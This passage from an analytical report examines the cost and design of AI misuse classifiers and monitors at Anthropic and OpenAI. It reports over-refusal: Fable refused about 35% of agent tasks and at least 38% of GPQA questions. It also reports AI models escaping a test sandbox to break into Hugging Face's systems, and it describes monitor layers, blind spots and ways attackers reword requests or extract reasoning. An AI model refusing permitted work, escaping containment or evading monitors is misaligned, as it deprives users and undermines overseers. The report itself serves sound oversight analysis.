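| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Fable still ranked first. |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | Fable refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% where Fable did all the work and 17.6% where the safeguards brought in Opus. |
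| Vals AI, overall index | Fable scored 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Fable scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. |

The GPQA result means that Fable refused at least 38% of the questions and that Opus then answered most or all of those correctly. Fallback made the false positives nearly harmless in this test because Opus was good enough at exam questions. The switch seems to have hurt performance more on long agent tasks, which are closer to the work people buy Fable for. But the flagged tasks weren't a random sample, so some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty.

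The testers also had trouble telling which model they were measuring. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, showed the switch to Opus in a separate log, not in the answer, so they had to search the logs. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days. Anthropic uses this data to detect attacks that spread over many requests and to find false positives.

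After Fable returned in July, many users thought Anthropic had made it less intelligent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) writes that an outside tester found that the model was the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side. The two have the same weights, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, but paddo writes that the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

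paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests took place on the fallback model. The tests may not reflect how often this happens in practice, but they point to a risk that the fallback rate doesn't capture. A switch that keeps dangerous abilities from an attacker can leave an ordinary user with a model that is easier to attack.

### Fewer false positives in August and September

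Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The researchers rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, such as questions about symptoms and lab results. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

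Anthropic also said it had started with such a broad classifier because a precise one would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months. It chose to block almost all biology so that it could offer the model for everything else, which left biologists with much of the burden of an early launch.

The update resembles what the displacement hypothesis predicts, because Anthropic gave a figure for how much fallbacks fell but none for missed harm. It said only that it had verified the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But the earlier classifier was unusually strict, so the new one could be far less intrusive, for example by no longer flagging questions about blood tests, without being much less safe.

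With Fable 5.1, released on September 1, Anthropic began allowing all users to look for flaws in source code, a routine part of secure programming. Because the model was better at cyberattacks than Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for other cyber requests. It reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch but more frequent flags than on Opus 5. The reduction in false positives doesn't cover harmless requests inside the margin, which Anthropic blocks on purpose.

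Customers can also get looser rules by proving who they are. Anthropic runs verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences, and on Opus 5 and 5.5 it also considers signs that an account is trustworthy. This makes sense under Elkan's rule because the same request is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a verified hospital laboratory.

### When a release depends on a classifier

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, in an essay quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause delayed some launches. The classifiers did not yet meet the standard that Amodei thought more capable models required.

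The same essay announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. It was a separate decision from the release pause, and only the pause depended on misuse classifiers.

The pause suggests that a company might fund better classifiers to launch a model sooner, even if they don't save computation. If it can't sell a new model until its classifier is good enough, improving the classifier is worth up to the revenue from an earlier launch. Hypothetically, if a new model would add $50 million a week in revenue and a better classifier would end a pause four weeks sooner, the improvement would be worth up to $200 million. By comparison, if serving the model costs $1 billion a year and the classifier adds 1% to that, eliminating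 the overhead would save $10 million a year.

Staffing gives this idea some support. Anthropic says that in the month before it launched Fable 5, it moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. It gave no absolute numbers, but this is the clearest link between a deadline and extra staff for any monitor covered so far. When Fable was withdrawn in June, Anthropic lost all sales of its best public model for more than two weeks, which shows what was at stake.

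The evidence from November is less specific. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that included pretraining and inference to safety work such as alignment, and connects the move with the training delay. The number of people working on misuse classifiers is not public.

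The weakness of this kind of funding is that it depends on the company keeping to its own standard. A manager who wants to launch can improve the classifier, but lowering the standard is quicker. So is widening the safety margin, which Anthropic did in June. Widening the margin is especially tempting for subjects that matter to few paying customers, because false positives there lose the least revenue. In November, Anthropic improved the classifier instead and accepted the delay.

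Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but pausing releases is a costly way to make the point. The pause may have cost Anthropic less than it seems, though. Customers could still buy a recent model, Fable 5.2, released on November 9, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

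## Classifiers against distillation, rival model development and subscription abuse

Two of the classifiers that Anthropic added with Fable 5 address threats to its own sales as well as to the public. One screens for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. The other screens for requests that could help someone build a rival to Claude. Anthropic gives safety reasons for both, but a company that cared only about profit would want them too. In 2026 Anthropic also stopped outside software from running on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, and in the process its abuse filters mistakenly banned some paying customers.

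### Requests for Claude's reasoning

Models such as Claude can write out their reasoning before they answer. A competitor can use this text as training data to teach its own model how the stronger model reaches its answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such reasoning a prime target for distillation and notes that companies typically hide the full version from users. Anyone who wants the full reasoning then has to get the model to repeat it in the visible reply.

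Anthropic's developer documentation lists a refusal category for such attempts, "reasoning_extraction". Typical triggers are a scratchpad that the model must fill in before answering, a field named "reasoning" in structured output, and a request for the model's reasoning word for word. These triggers can also appear in a tool description or in the standing instructions that a developer sends with every request. Developers often used scratchpads to make older models more accurate, so a harmless prompt written for an earlier model could set off the classifier repeatedly.

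Developers can still ask for a short explanation of an answer or read a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and tells developers to change the prompt instead. This may be because a weaker model's reasoning could still help a competitor, whereas a weaker model is a reasonable substitute when the danger is expert knowledge of viruses.

The documentation warns that harmless work can trigger the cyber, biology and frontier-development categories, but gives no such warning for reasoning extraction. Anthropic may consider it correct to flag every request for verbatim reasoning, whatever the developer's purpose.

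### Different reasons for the same classifier

Anthropic has explained its classifier for frontier model development in several ways:

| Where | Reason given |
|---|---|
| System card, June 2026 | Claude could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Building competing models also breaks Anthropic's terms. |
| Spokesperson, June 2026 | The terms forbid competing models. Foreign adversaries could use Claude to improve their chips. |
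| Developer documentation, late 2026 | The request could help develop competing models, which the commercial terms restrict. |

In the system card, Anthropic admits it is uncertain how severe the risk of speeding up AI development is. It says the classifier narrowly targets work such as pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic puts the terms of service second in its argument, as a rule that the most dangerous developers would ignore. In a heading elsewhere in the card, it calls the same measures "competitive use safeguards".

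The documentation omits the safety reason. That doesn't prove the motive was commercial, since the documentation is meant to explain in one line why a developer's request failed, and a contract term is easy to cite.

The safety and commercial reasons call for different rules, however. If safety were the only concern, Anthropic could help a competitor with strong safeguards and refuse a careless university group with no plans to sell anything, whereas a purely commercial policy would do the opposite. A classifier that looks for pretraining pipelines would flag both groups. Anthropic's verification programs don't cover model development, so a careful competitor seems to have no way to get an exemption, which fits the commercial reason better.

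Anthropic was also enforcing the commercial terms before it had this classifier. In January 2026, staff at Elon Musk's AI company xAI lost access to Claude in the coding tool Cursor, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. An xAI co-founder told staff that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy for all its major competitors. Cutting off a known rival's accounts is simple, but the classifier extends the restriction to people who hide their identity, which is the concern described in the system card.

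### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, its announcement covered the cyber, biology and distillation classifiers and promised to tell users about every switch to Opus. The safeguard for frontier development appeared only in the 319-page system card. According to the original passage, quoted in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable would keep answering requests about frontier development, but Anthropic would secretly make it less effective. Anthropic might alter the prompt, add numbers to the model's activations to steer its behavior, or adjust a small set of its weights.

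According to the original system card, Fable itself wrote the weakened answer, although *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a switch to a less capable model. A switch to Opus could have saved computation, but a weakened Fable needs about as much as usual, so saving on inference is an unlikely motive for the hidden design.

The original card, as quoted by thezvi, estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 1% of all traffic, about 3% of their requests would have been affected.

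Researchers objected quickly. Lambert accepted the visible cyber and biology classifiers, even though they were frustrating to use. But he argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is misaligned, and that he could no longer trust Fable for his own work building models. He saw the policy as a mix of reasonable safety measures and "market entrenchment", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used another classifier instead.

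Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, criticized the safety rationale. He wrote that if the aim was to slow down AI that improves itself, the leading company should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stop advancing. His proposal would address the overall pace of development, but not Anthropic's narrower worry about developers with weaker safeguards, because they would catch up faster.

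Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb, reproduces the company's statement. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it. A hidden one could be narrower, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized, but warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

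The trade-off is real because visible refusals help attackers. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 10% chance of getting past the classifier. An attacker who sees every refusal can keep rewording the request, with a 90% chance of getting through within 22 attempts. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker gets 22 answers and has to work out which of them Fable wrote at full strength. Anthropic would have to cut the chance per attempt to 1% to reduce the chance of success over 22 visible attempts to about 20%. With the same classifier, that would require a lower threshold, which would produce more false positives.

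While the safeguard was hidden, users didn't know when a classifier had flagged them and couldn't report mistakes, so the claim of very few false positives rested on Anthropic's own measurements. After the change, users could complain through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, and Anthropic said it would use their reports to tune the classifiers. In a reply to the statement, one developer pointed out that silent changes had also made it impossible to benchmark one's own work with the model.

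### Finding copying campaigns

Distillation is hard to recognize from a single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

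In that post, published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
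| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same groups. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

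Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these companies went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. In response, Anthropic built classifiers for distillation patterns, including attempts to draw out reasoning, and tools to detect coordination between accounts. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, which fraudsters had exploited most often, so genuine security researchers face stricter checks too.

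According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory then ran an even larger campaign, using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for almost 29 million exchanges. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the campaign from April 22 to June 5 and reports that Anthropic described it in a June 10 letter to two US senators. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might send. A per-account limit low enough to catch most of this traffic would also catch many ordinary customers, so Anthropic has to compare accounts with one another.

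These are Anthropic's allegations, and Lambert thinks the company has disclosed too little to be fully believed. He suspects that the copying depends on jailbreaks that expose the model's reasoning, and that AI companies can't fully prevent these without making their models much less intelligent. If he is right, commercial interests limit this defense too, because a complete fix would make the product worse.

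OpenAI has described the same problem in less detail. Early in 2026 it told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models with increasingly sophisticated methods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. OpenAI's countermeasures had evidently not stopped these efforts. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* quotes OpenAI as accepting some uses of distillation, but not its use to build "imitation frontier AI models". Google reported at the same time that it had stopped frequent, commercially motivated attempts to copy Gemini. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged existing defenses against distillation insufficient.

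On safety, Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread to authoritarian governments or, if the copies are open, to anyone. But the February post also says that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked outside experts what this meant for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Jay Ritter, who studies such listings, thought investors would worry mainly about future profits. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thought copying might instead show how valuable Claude was.

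Anthropic has asked Congress for stricter export controls. A former US official told Osmonbekov that existing controls don't apply, because sending questions to a model doesn't count as exporting it. Unless that changes, Anthropic has to rely largely on its own detection, which is a strong reason to fund it.

### Subscriptions and outside tools

Anthropic's action against outside coding tools was more clearly connected to money. Programs such as OpenCode let people use a Claude subscription to run automated coding sessions by making their requests look like they came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. Anthropic blocked such requests in January 2026. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, explained that unauthorized tools caused bugs and usage patterns that the company couldn't diagnose, and that users then blamed Claude.

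VentureBeat reports that Anthropic deliberately blocked the tools, but that its abuse filters automatically banned some accounts by mistake. Shihipar acknowledged the error, and Anthropic began reversing the bans. VentureBeat does not give the number of banned accounts or mention compensation. It presents the bans as a side effect of the new block, but if the filters had already been banning people for using these tools, the block would also have protected customers from further bans.

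A program that runs through the night and disguises its identity looks a lot like a reseller's account or a distillation campaign. A filter that looks for those signs could easily flag a hobbyist by mistake, even if no one at Anthropic designed it to protect subscription revenue.

One user estimated that a month of heavy Claude Code use on the $200 plan could cost more than $1,000 at API prices. If computation costs Anthropic half its API prices, as assumed earlier for fallback, Anthropic loses money on a $200 subscriber whose monthly use exceeds $400 at those prices. It would lose $300 a month on a subscriber whose use came to $1,000.

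Agents can use far more. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computation at API prices in a single day. Few subscribers could have kept this up for long, because the plans had usage limits. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) mentions caps on five-hour sessions at busy times. But some users reported that their costs rose 10- to 50-fold when they lost the flat rate.

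Outside tools could also make the same work more expensive to run. An agent resends its whole conversation at every step, so it relies heavily on the prompt cache to keep costs down. A tool that changes the beginning of the prompt each time loses that saving. According to Natural 20's *Claude Code just changed overnight*, Anthropic argued that OpenClaw and similar tools used the cache poorly. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had submitted improvements to OpenClaw's code.

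Shihipar, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that a high rate of cache reuse lets Anthropic offer more generous subscriptions, so his team runs automatic alerts on the rate and declares an incident when it falls too low. By contrast, the bioweapon classifiers for contractor chats were off for 11 months. Contractors aren't subscribers, and one lapse is weak evidence about Anthropic's other monitoring, but engineers evidently heard about lost savings faster than about the classifiers being off.

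On April 4, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw and said it would extend the restriction to other outside tools. Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for what they used. Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on extra usage. Cherny described capacity as "a resource we manage thoughtfully" and said Anthropic was prioritizing people who used its own products and API.

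Enforcement by classifier was again less consistent than the policy. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who posts on Hacker News as steipete, wrote that Anthropic still blocked parts of OpenClaw's standing instructions after Cherny had publicly allowed a certain kind of use. People could get around the classifier by changing a few names, and Anthropic seemed to have changed it as they did so. Neas reports in *Anthropic Broke My OpenClaw Stack. GPT 5.4 Put It Back Together* that Cherny thought some of the blocking looked like an overactive abuse classifier. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, so he was no longer a neutral witness.

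In May, Anthropic let subscribers use outside tools again, with a separate monthly credit to limit the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic relaxed the restriction once it could limit the cost, which is good evidence that the restriction was about cost and capacity. Competition may also have played a part, since Anthropic kept Claude Code in the same subscriptions and the flat rate therefore favored its own tool after April.

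### Funding, staff and users' patience

The funding hypothesis is plausible for distillation. Anthropic says it continues to "invest heavily" in detecting it, and the potential return is large. If investors believed that copying would reduce the value of a trillion-dollar company by 1%, the company would lose $10 billion in value. Tools that connect accounts through payment methods and timing could also help find a criminal group that splits a cyberattack into harmless-looking requests. Anthropic hasn't said whether its misuse teams use the tools this way, and the fact that teams could share them doesn't show why the company built them.

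Fallbacks triggered by the commercial classifiers can also leave users less willing to tolerate fallbacks from the safety classifiers. Suppose many customers will leave if more than 5% of sessions trigger a fallback. If the frontier-development classifier triggers one in 1% of sessions, the cyber and biology classifiers can together do so in only another 4%. Anthropic said in its June statement that the frontier-development safeguard would produce more false positives for a time, and that it was tuning the biology and cyber classifiers to flag fewer harmless requests. Those changes would be consistent with such a tradeoff, but the biology classifier was so broad at launch that Anthropic had good reason to narrow it anyway.

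The order in which Anthropic introduced its classifiers doesn't suggest that commercial harms came first. Its bioweapon classifiers went into use in May 2025, nine months before the company described its distillation classifiers and more than a year before Fable's safeguard for frontier development. Staffing provides even less evidence. Anthropic said it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards before Fable's launch but has given no comparable figure for distillation or subscription abuse.

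## OpenAI's separately budgeted safety reasoning and agent monitoring

Anthropic's current jailbreak classifiers add about 1% to the cost of inference, and Google's probes add even less. OpenAI has reported much higher overheads for two of its systems. In October 2025 it said that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of compute in some product launches. In August 2026 it estimated that monitoring its internal agents takes about 20% as much compute as the monitored activity. Neither system is known to save compute or bring in revenue, so OpenAI should have had trouble justifying them if monitors needed such benefits to get funded.

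### Topic classifiers and Safety Reasoner

The cheapest checks at OpenAI are classifiers like those in its Moderation API, which developers use to screen text. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is not given the policy itself and has to infer it from the examples. OpenAI also used the Moderation API and other safety classifiers to filter harmful material out of GPT-5's training data, so improving these classifiers can benefit developers and model training as well as ChatGPT.

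For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers of this type, which decide only whether a text is about the subject. OpenAI tunes them for high recall, so they catch nearly all relevant texts but also flag many irrelevant ones. A reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then reviews the flagged texts.

Anthropic's probe instead estimates whether an exchange is harmful. Recognizing a subject is easier for a small model than judging harm, but filtering by subject limits the savings. If 3% of messages are about biology, Safety Reasoner has to review about 3% of messages, even if only one in 100,000 is dangerous. OpenAI could reduce that share by raising the small model's threshold, but it would then miss some messages about biology.

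Safety Reasoner applies OpenAI's written policy to a model's output and assigns the output to a category in a detailed taxonomy. The category determines how the system responds. ChatGPT's safety routing, by contrast, changes which model answers. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to label content by rewarding it when its judgment matched that of human experts. For image generation and for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, Safety Reasoner evaluates the output in steps and can block it while the user waits. In some other cases, it runs in the background so that the user gets a fast answer, and OpenAI can still intervene if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe.

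### Editing a policy or retraining a classifier

Along with that account, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of the same approach that anyone can download and modify. It comes in two sizes, roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. A developer gives the model a policy and a piece of content, and it returns a verdict with its reasoning.

To change what the model flags, the developer edits the policy, and the change applies from the next request. With a trained classifier, the developer has to find and relabel the affected examples, then retrain. OpenAI recommends using a written policy for harms that are new or still changing, for subjects too subtle for a small classifier, and for risks with too few examples to train on. A developer can also read the model's reasoning behind a wrong verdict, which may reveal an ambiguous sentence in the policy.

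The drawback is that the model has to read the policy and write out its reasoning for every decision. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a page on a marketplace for AI models, lists a price of $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. Suppose the policy is 2,000 tokens long, the message 500, and the reasoning and verdict 300. A million decisions then cost:

| | Written policy | Classifier that reads only the message, at the same input price |
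|---|---|---|
| Policy | $150.00 | – |
| Message | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Reasoning and verdict | $90.00 | – |
| Total | $277.50 | $37.50 |

The written policy costs about seven times as much, and the real gap is probably larger because many classifiers are much smaller than 20 billion parameters. Prompt caching would lower the cost, since every request can begin with the same policy. If reused text cost a tenth of the normal price, the total would fall to about $142.

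The flexibility is worth the money only if the company makes few enough decisions between policy changes. In this example the classifier saves $240 per million decisions, so if relabeling and retraining cost $10,000 for each change, it becomes cheaper after about 42 million decisions under the same policy. A forum that makes a million decisions a month and changes its rules every few months is better off with the written policy. Training a classifier makes more sense for a service that checks a billion messages a month under stable rules. OpenAI's cascade has some of both advantages, because the fast classifiers handle the volume and the subject of biology stays the same even when the policy on it changes.

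A reasoning model isn't always more accurate either. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends training one for more complex risks. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores on ToxicChat, the collection of user prompts on which Meyoyan and Del Corro tested their probes on a small Llama model. Together, the results show what training on the right examples is worth:

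| Classifier | Source of the rules | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention probe | Examples from ToxicChat | 84.5 |
| Safety Reasoner | Written policy | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | Written policy | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | Written policy | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | Written policy | 79.3 |
| Self-attention probe | Examples from other data | 72.9 |

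The probe did best on the kinds of data it had trained on and worst on other kinds. The two research groups may have set up the test differently, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did no better than the smaller one. Both scored 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation test, which suggests that a developer might as well use the cheaper one for ordinary moderation.

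OpenAI also suggests uses that have little to do with safety. A gaming forum could write a policy to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site could write one to find fake reviews. A company that installs the model to protect its reviews could add a self-harm policy without training anything, though it would pay for the extra decisions. This is a cheap way to create a dual-purpose monitor, and it avoids one problem with shared classifiers, because changing the review policy doesn't change the self-harm policy.

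### What the 16% figure covers

OpenAI says that in some recent launches, the share of total compute devoted to safety reasoning "has ranged as high as 16%". This is a maximum for certain launches, not an average or the share of all OpenAI's compute that goes to safety. OpenAI doesn't name the launches or define total compute, which presumably means the compute used to run the product. The figure also seems to exclude the small classifiers, since it refers only to safety reasoning.

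Inference overhead is the compute spent on safety divided by the compute spent on everything else, rather than by the total. If safety reasoning uses 16 of every 100 units of compute, the overhead is 16/84, or about 19%. That is close to the 20% OpenAI later reported for agent monitoring and the 23.7% Anthropic estimated for its 2025 jailbreak classifiers, though the three systems are quite different.

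OpenAI attributes the high share to its practice of often launching products with a strict policy, giving Safety Reasoner a lot of compute to apply it carefully, and adjusting the policy as it learns how people use the product. The 16% is therefore probably a peak from the early weeks of a launch. Under Elkan's rule, a company has good reason to spend more on closer checking until it knows how likely harmful requests are. If spending later fell, the percentage alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether the risk had turned out to be small or the company had wanted the compute for something else.

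### Monitoring agents before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI also monitors its own models while they work inside the company. These agents can write and run code, use internal tools and sometimes reach sensitive systems, so the monitor checks for harmful actions by the model as well as by people. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described the system as of March. After each coding agent's session ended, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed it, including the agent's tool use and internal reasoning. The monitor checked for behavior that conflicted with the user's intent or company rules, and passed suspicious cases to people.

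OpenAI applied this kind of monitoring mainly to the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments of its most advanced models and its largest reinforcement learning runs. In these runs, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI did not monitor every training run or every other use of models with tools.

The incident happened in work outside this coverage. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when they escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

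In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it used only internally, and says GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for the test to measure the models' full capabilities. It concludes that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had suitable monitoring when the models broke out and needed to extend it to internal tests.

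There had also been warnings. In May, the models began communicating with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they caused an outage in an internal service. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed models getting out of their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. More compute for monitoring would not have helped unless someone was also required to act on the results.

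### Wider coverage in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a new monitoring system on August 18. Probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, run at every token the model writes. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. The investigators check the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

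| | Before the incident | From August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The most advanced reinforcement learning runs | All reinforcement learning with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol |
| Evaluations | Not all evaluations with tools | All evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol |
| Other internal use | Deployments of the most advanced models, including coding agents | The same, plus all use of Astra with tools |
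| When checks run | After the session, for coding agents in March | At every token the model writes |
| Response | People review suspicious cases | Staff expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem in 30 minutes |

Astra was a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The deadline in the last row applies when the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, which triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI separately aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern.

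The response rule may matter as much as the new probes. In May, staff saw a problem and could let the test run, but now they need a positive reason to let it continue. In Elkan's terms, OpenAI has decided in advance that an unnecessary pause is much less harmful than a missed breach, so researchers don't have to weigh the two during a test.

### What the 20% pays for

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is a slight overstatement, because if agents use 100 units of compute and monitoring uses 20, monitoring uses a sixth of the total.

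For training runs the share is smaller still, because reinforcement learning uses compute to update the model's parameters as well as inference to produce its attempts. If the attempts account for 60% of a run's compute, monitoring adds 12% to the run's total compute. The effect on OpenAI's whole computing bill depends on how much of its work falls under the new rules, which OpenAI had not disclosed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring adds 2% to the bill if monitored inference makes up a tenth of it, and 10% if it makes up half.

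The probes themselves are probably a tiny part of the cost. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October, names four automated layers followed by a human response. An invented set of numbers shows how a system that begins with cheap probes can still add up to 20%:

| Layer | Share of activity it checks | Cost, as % of the agent's own compute for that activity | Addition to overhead |
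|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Model-based reviewer | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Investigative agent | 1% | 700% | 7% |
| Automated investigation | 0.1% | 6,000% | 6% |
| Total | | | 20.1% |

Investigating an activity can cost many times as much as the activity itself, because the investigator may have to read hours of work and compare it with other records. In this example, the last layer checks only one session in 1,000 but accounts for almost a third of the cost. Without the probes, the model-based reviewer would have to read everything, and the overhead would be about 83%. So even OpenAI, which has accepted a high cost, relies on reused computation to keep that cost from being several times higher.

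Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers also start with a probe but cost about a twentieth as much in relative terms. One likely reason is that they judge a single exchange, whereas OpenAI's investigators review everything an agent has done. OpenAI can also send its investigators more activity, because a false positive inside the company delays a colleague's experiment rather than a customer's work.

The larger bill gives OpenAI a stronger reason to economize. If the probes sent half as much activity to the later layers, and each of those layers shrank in proportion, the overhead in the example would fall by ten percentage points. The same change would lower Anthropic's by about half a point. To judge whether this was safe, OpenAI would need to know how many real problems the probes had missed.

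### A random sample of unflagged activity

Ordinary review can't answer that question, because the later layers receive only what the probes pass on. In March, according to Tarre, OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor missed problems in real use. In the October account, OpenAI partly addresses this by sending a random sample of unflagged activity for review as part of its audits of internal traffic.

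Suppose the agents run a million sessions in a month, the probes pass on 100,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 200 real problems. That leaves 900,000 unflagged sessions. Reviewers check a random 1% of these, or 9,000 sessions, and find one real problem. Each session in the sample stands for 100 unflagged sessions, so the estimate is that the probes missed 100 problems:

missed problems ≈ problems found in sample × (unflagged sessions / sessions in sample)

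share caught ≈ 200 / (200 + 100) = 67%

The estimate works because the sessions are sampled at random, regardless of their probe scores. At the costs in the earlier example, checking these 9,000 sessions with the model-based reviewer adds only about 0.6 percentage points to the overhead.

The result is very uncertain, however, when problems are rare. Finding one problem in 9,000 unflagged sessions is compatible with the probes having missed anywhere from about three to more than 550, and so having caught between 26% and 99%. If the reviewers had found none, OpenAI could be 95% confident only that the probes had missed fewer than about 300, and so had caught at least 40%. To show with the same confidence that the probes caught at least 90%, reviewers would have to check about 110,000 unflagged sessions and find no problems. That is more sessions than the probes passed on, and checking them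 would add almost eight percentage points to the overhead.

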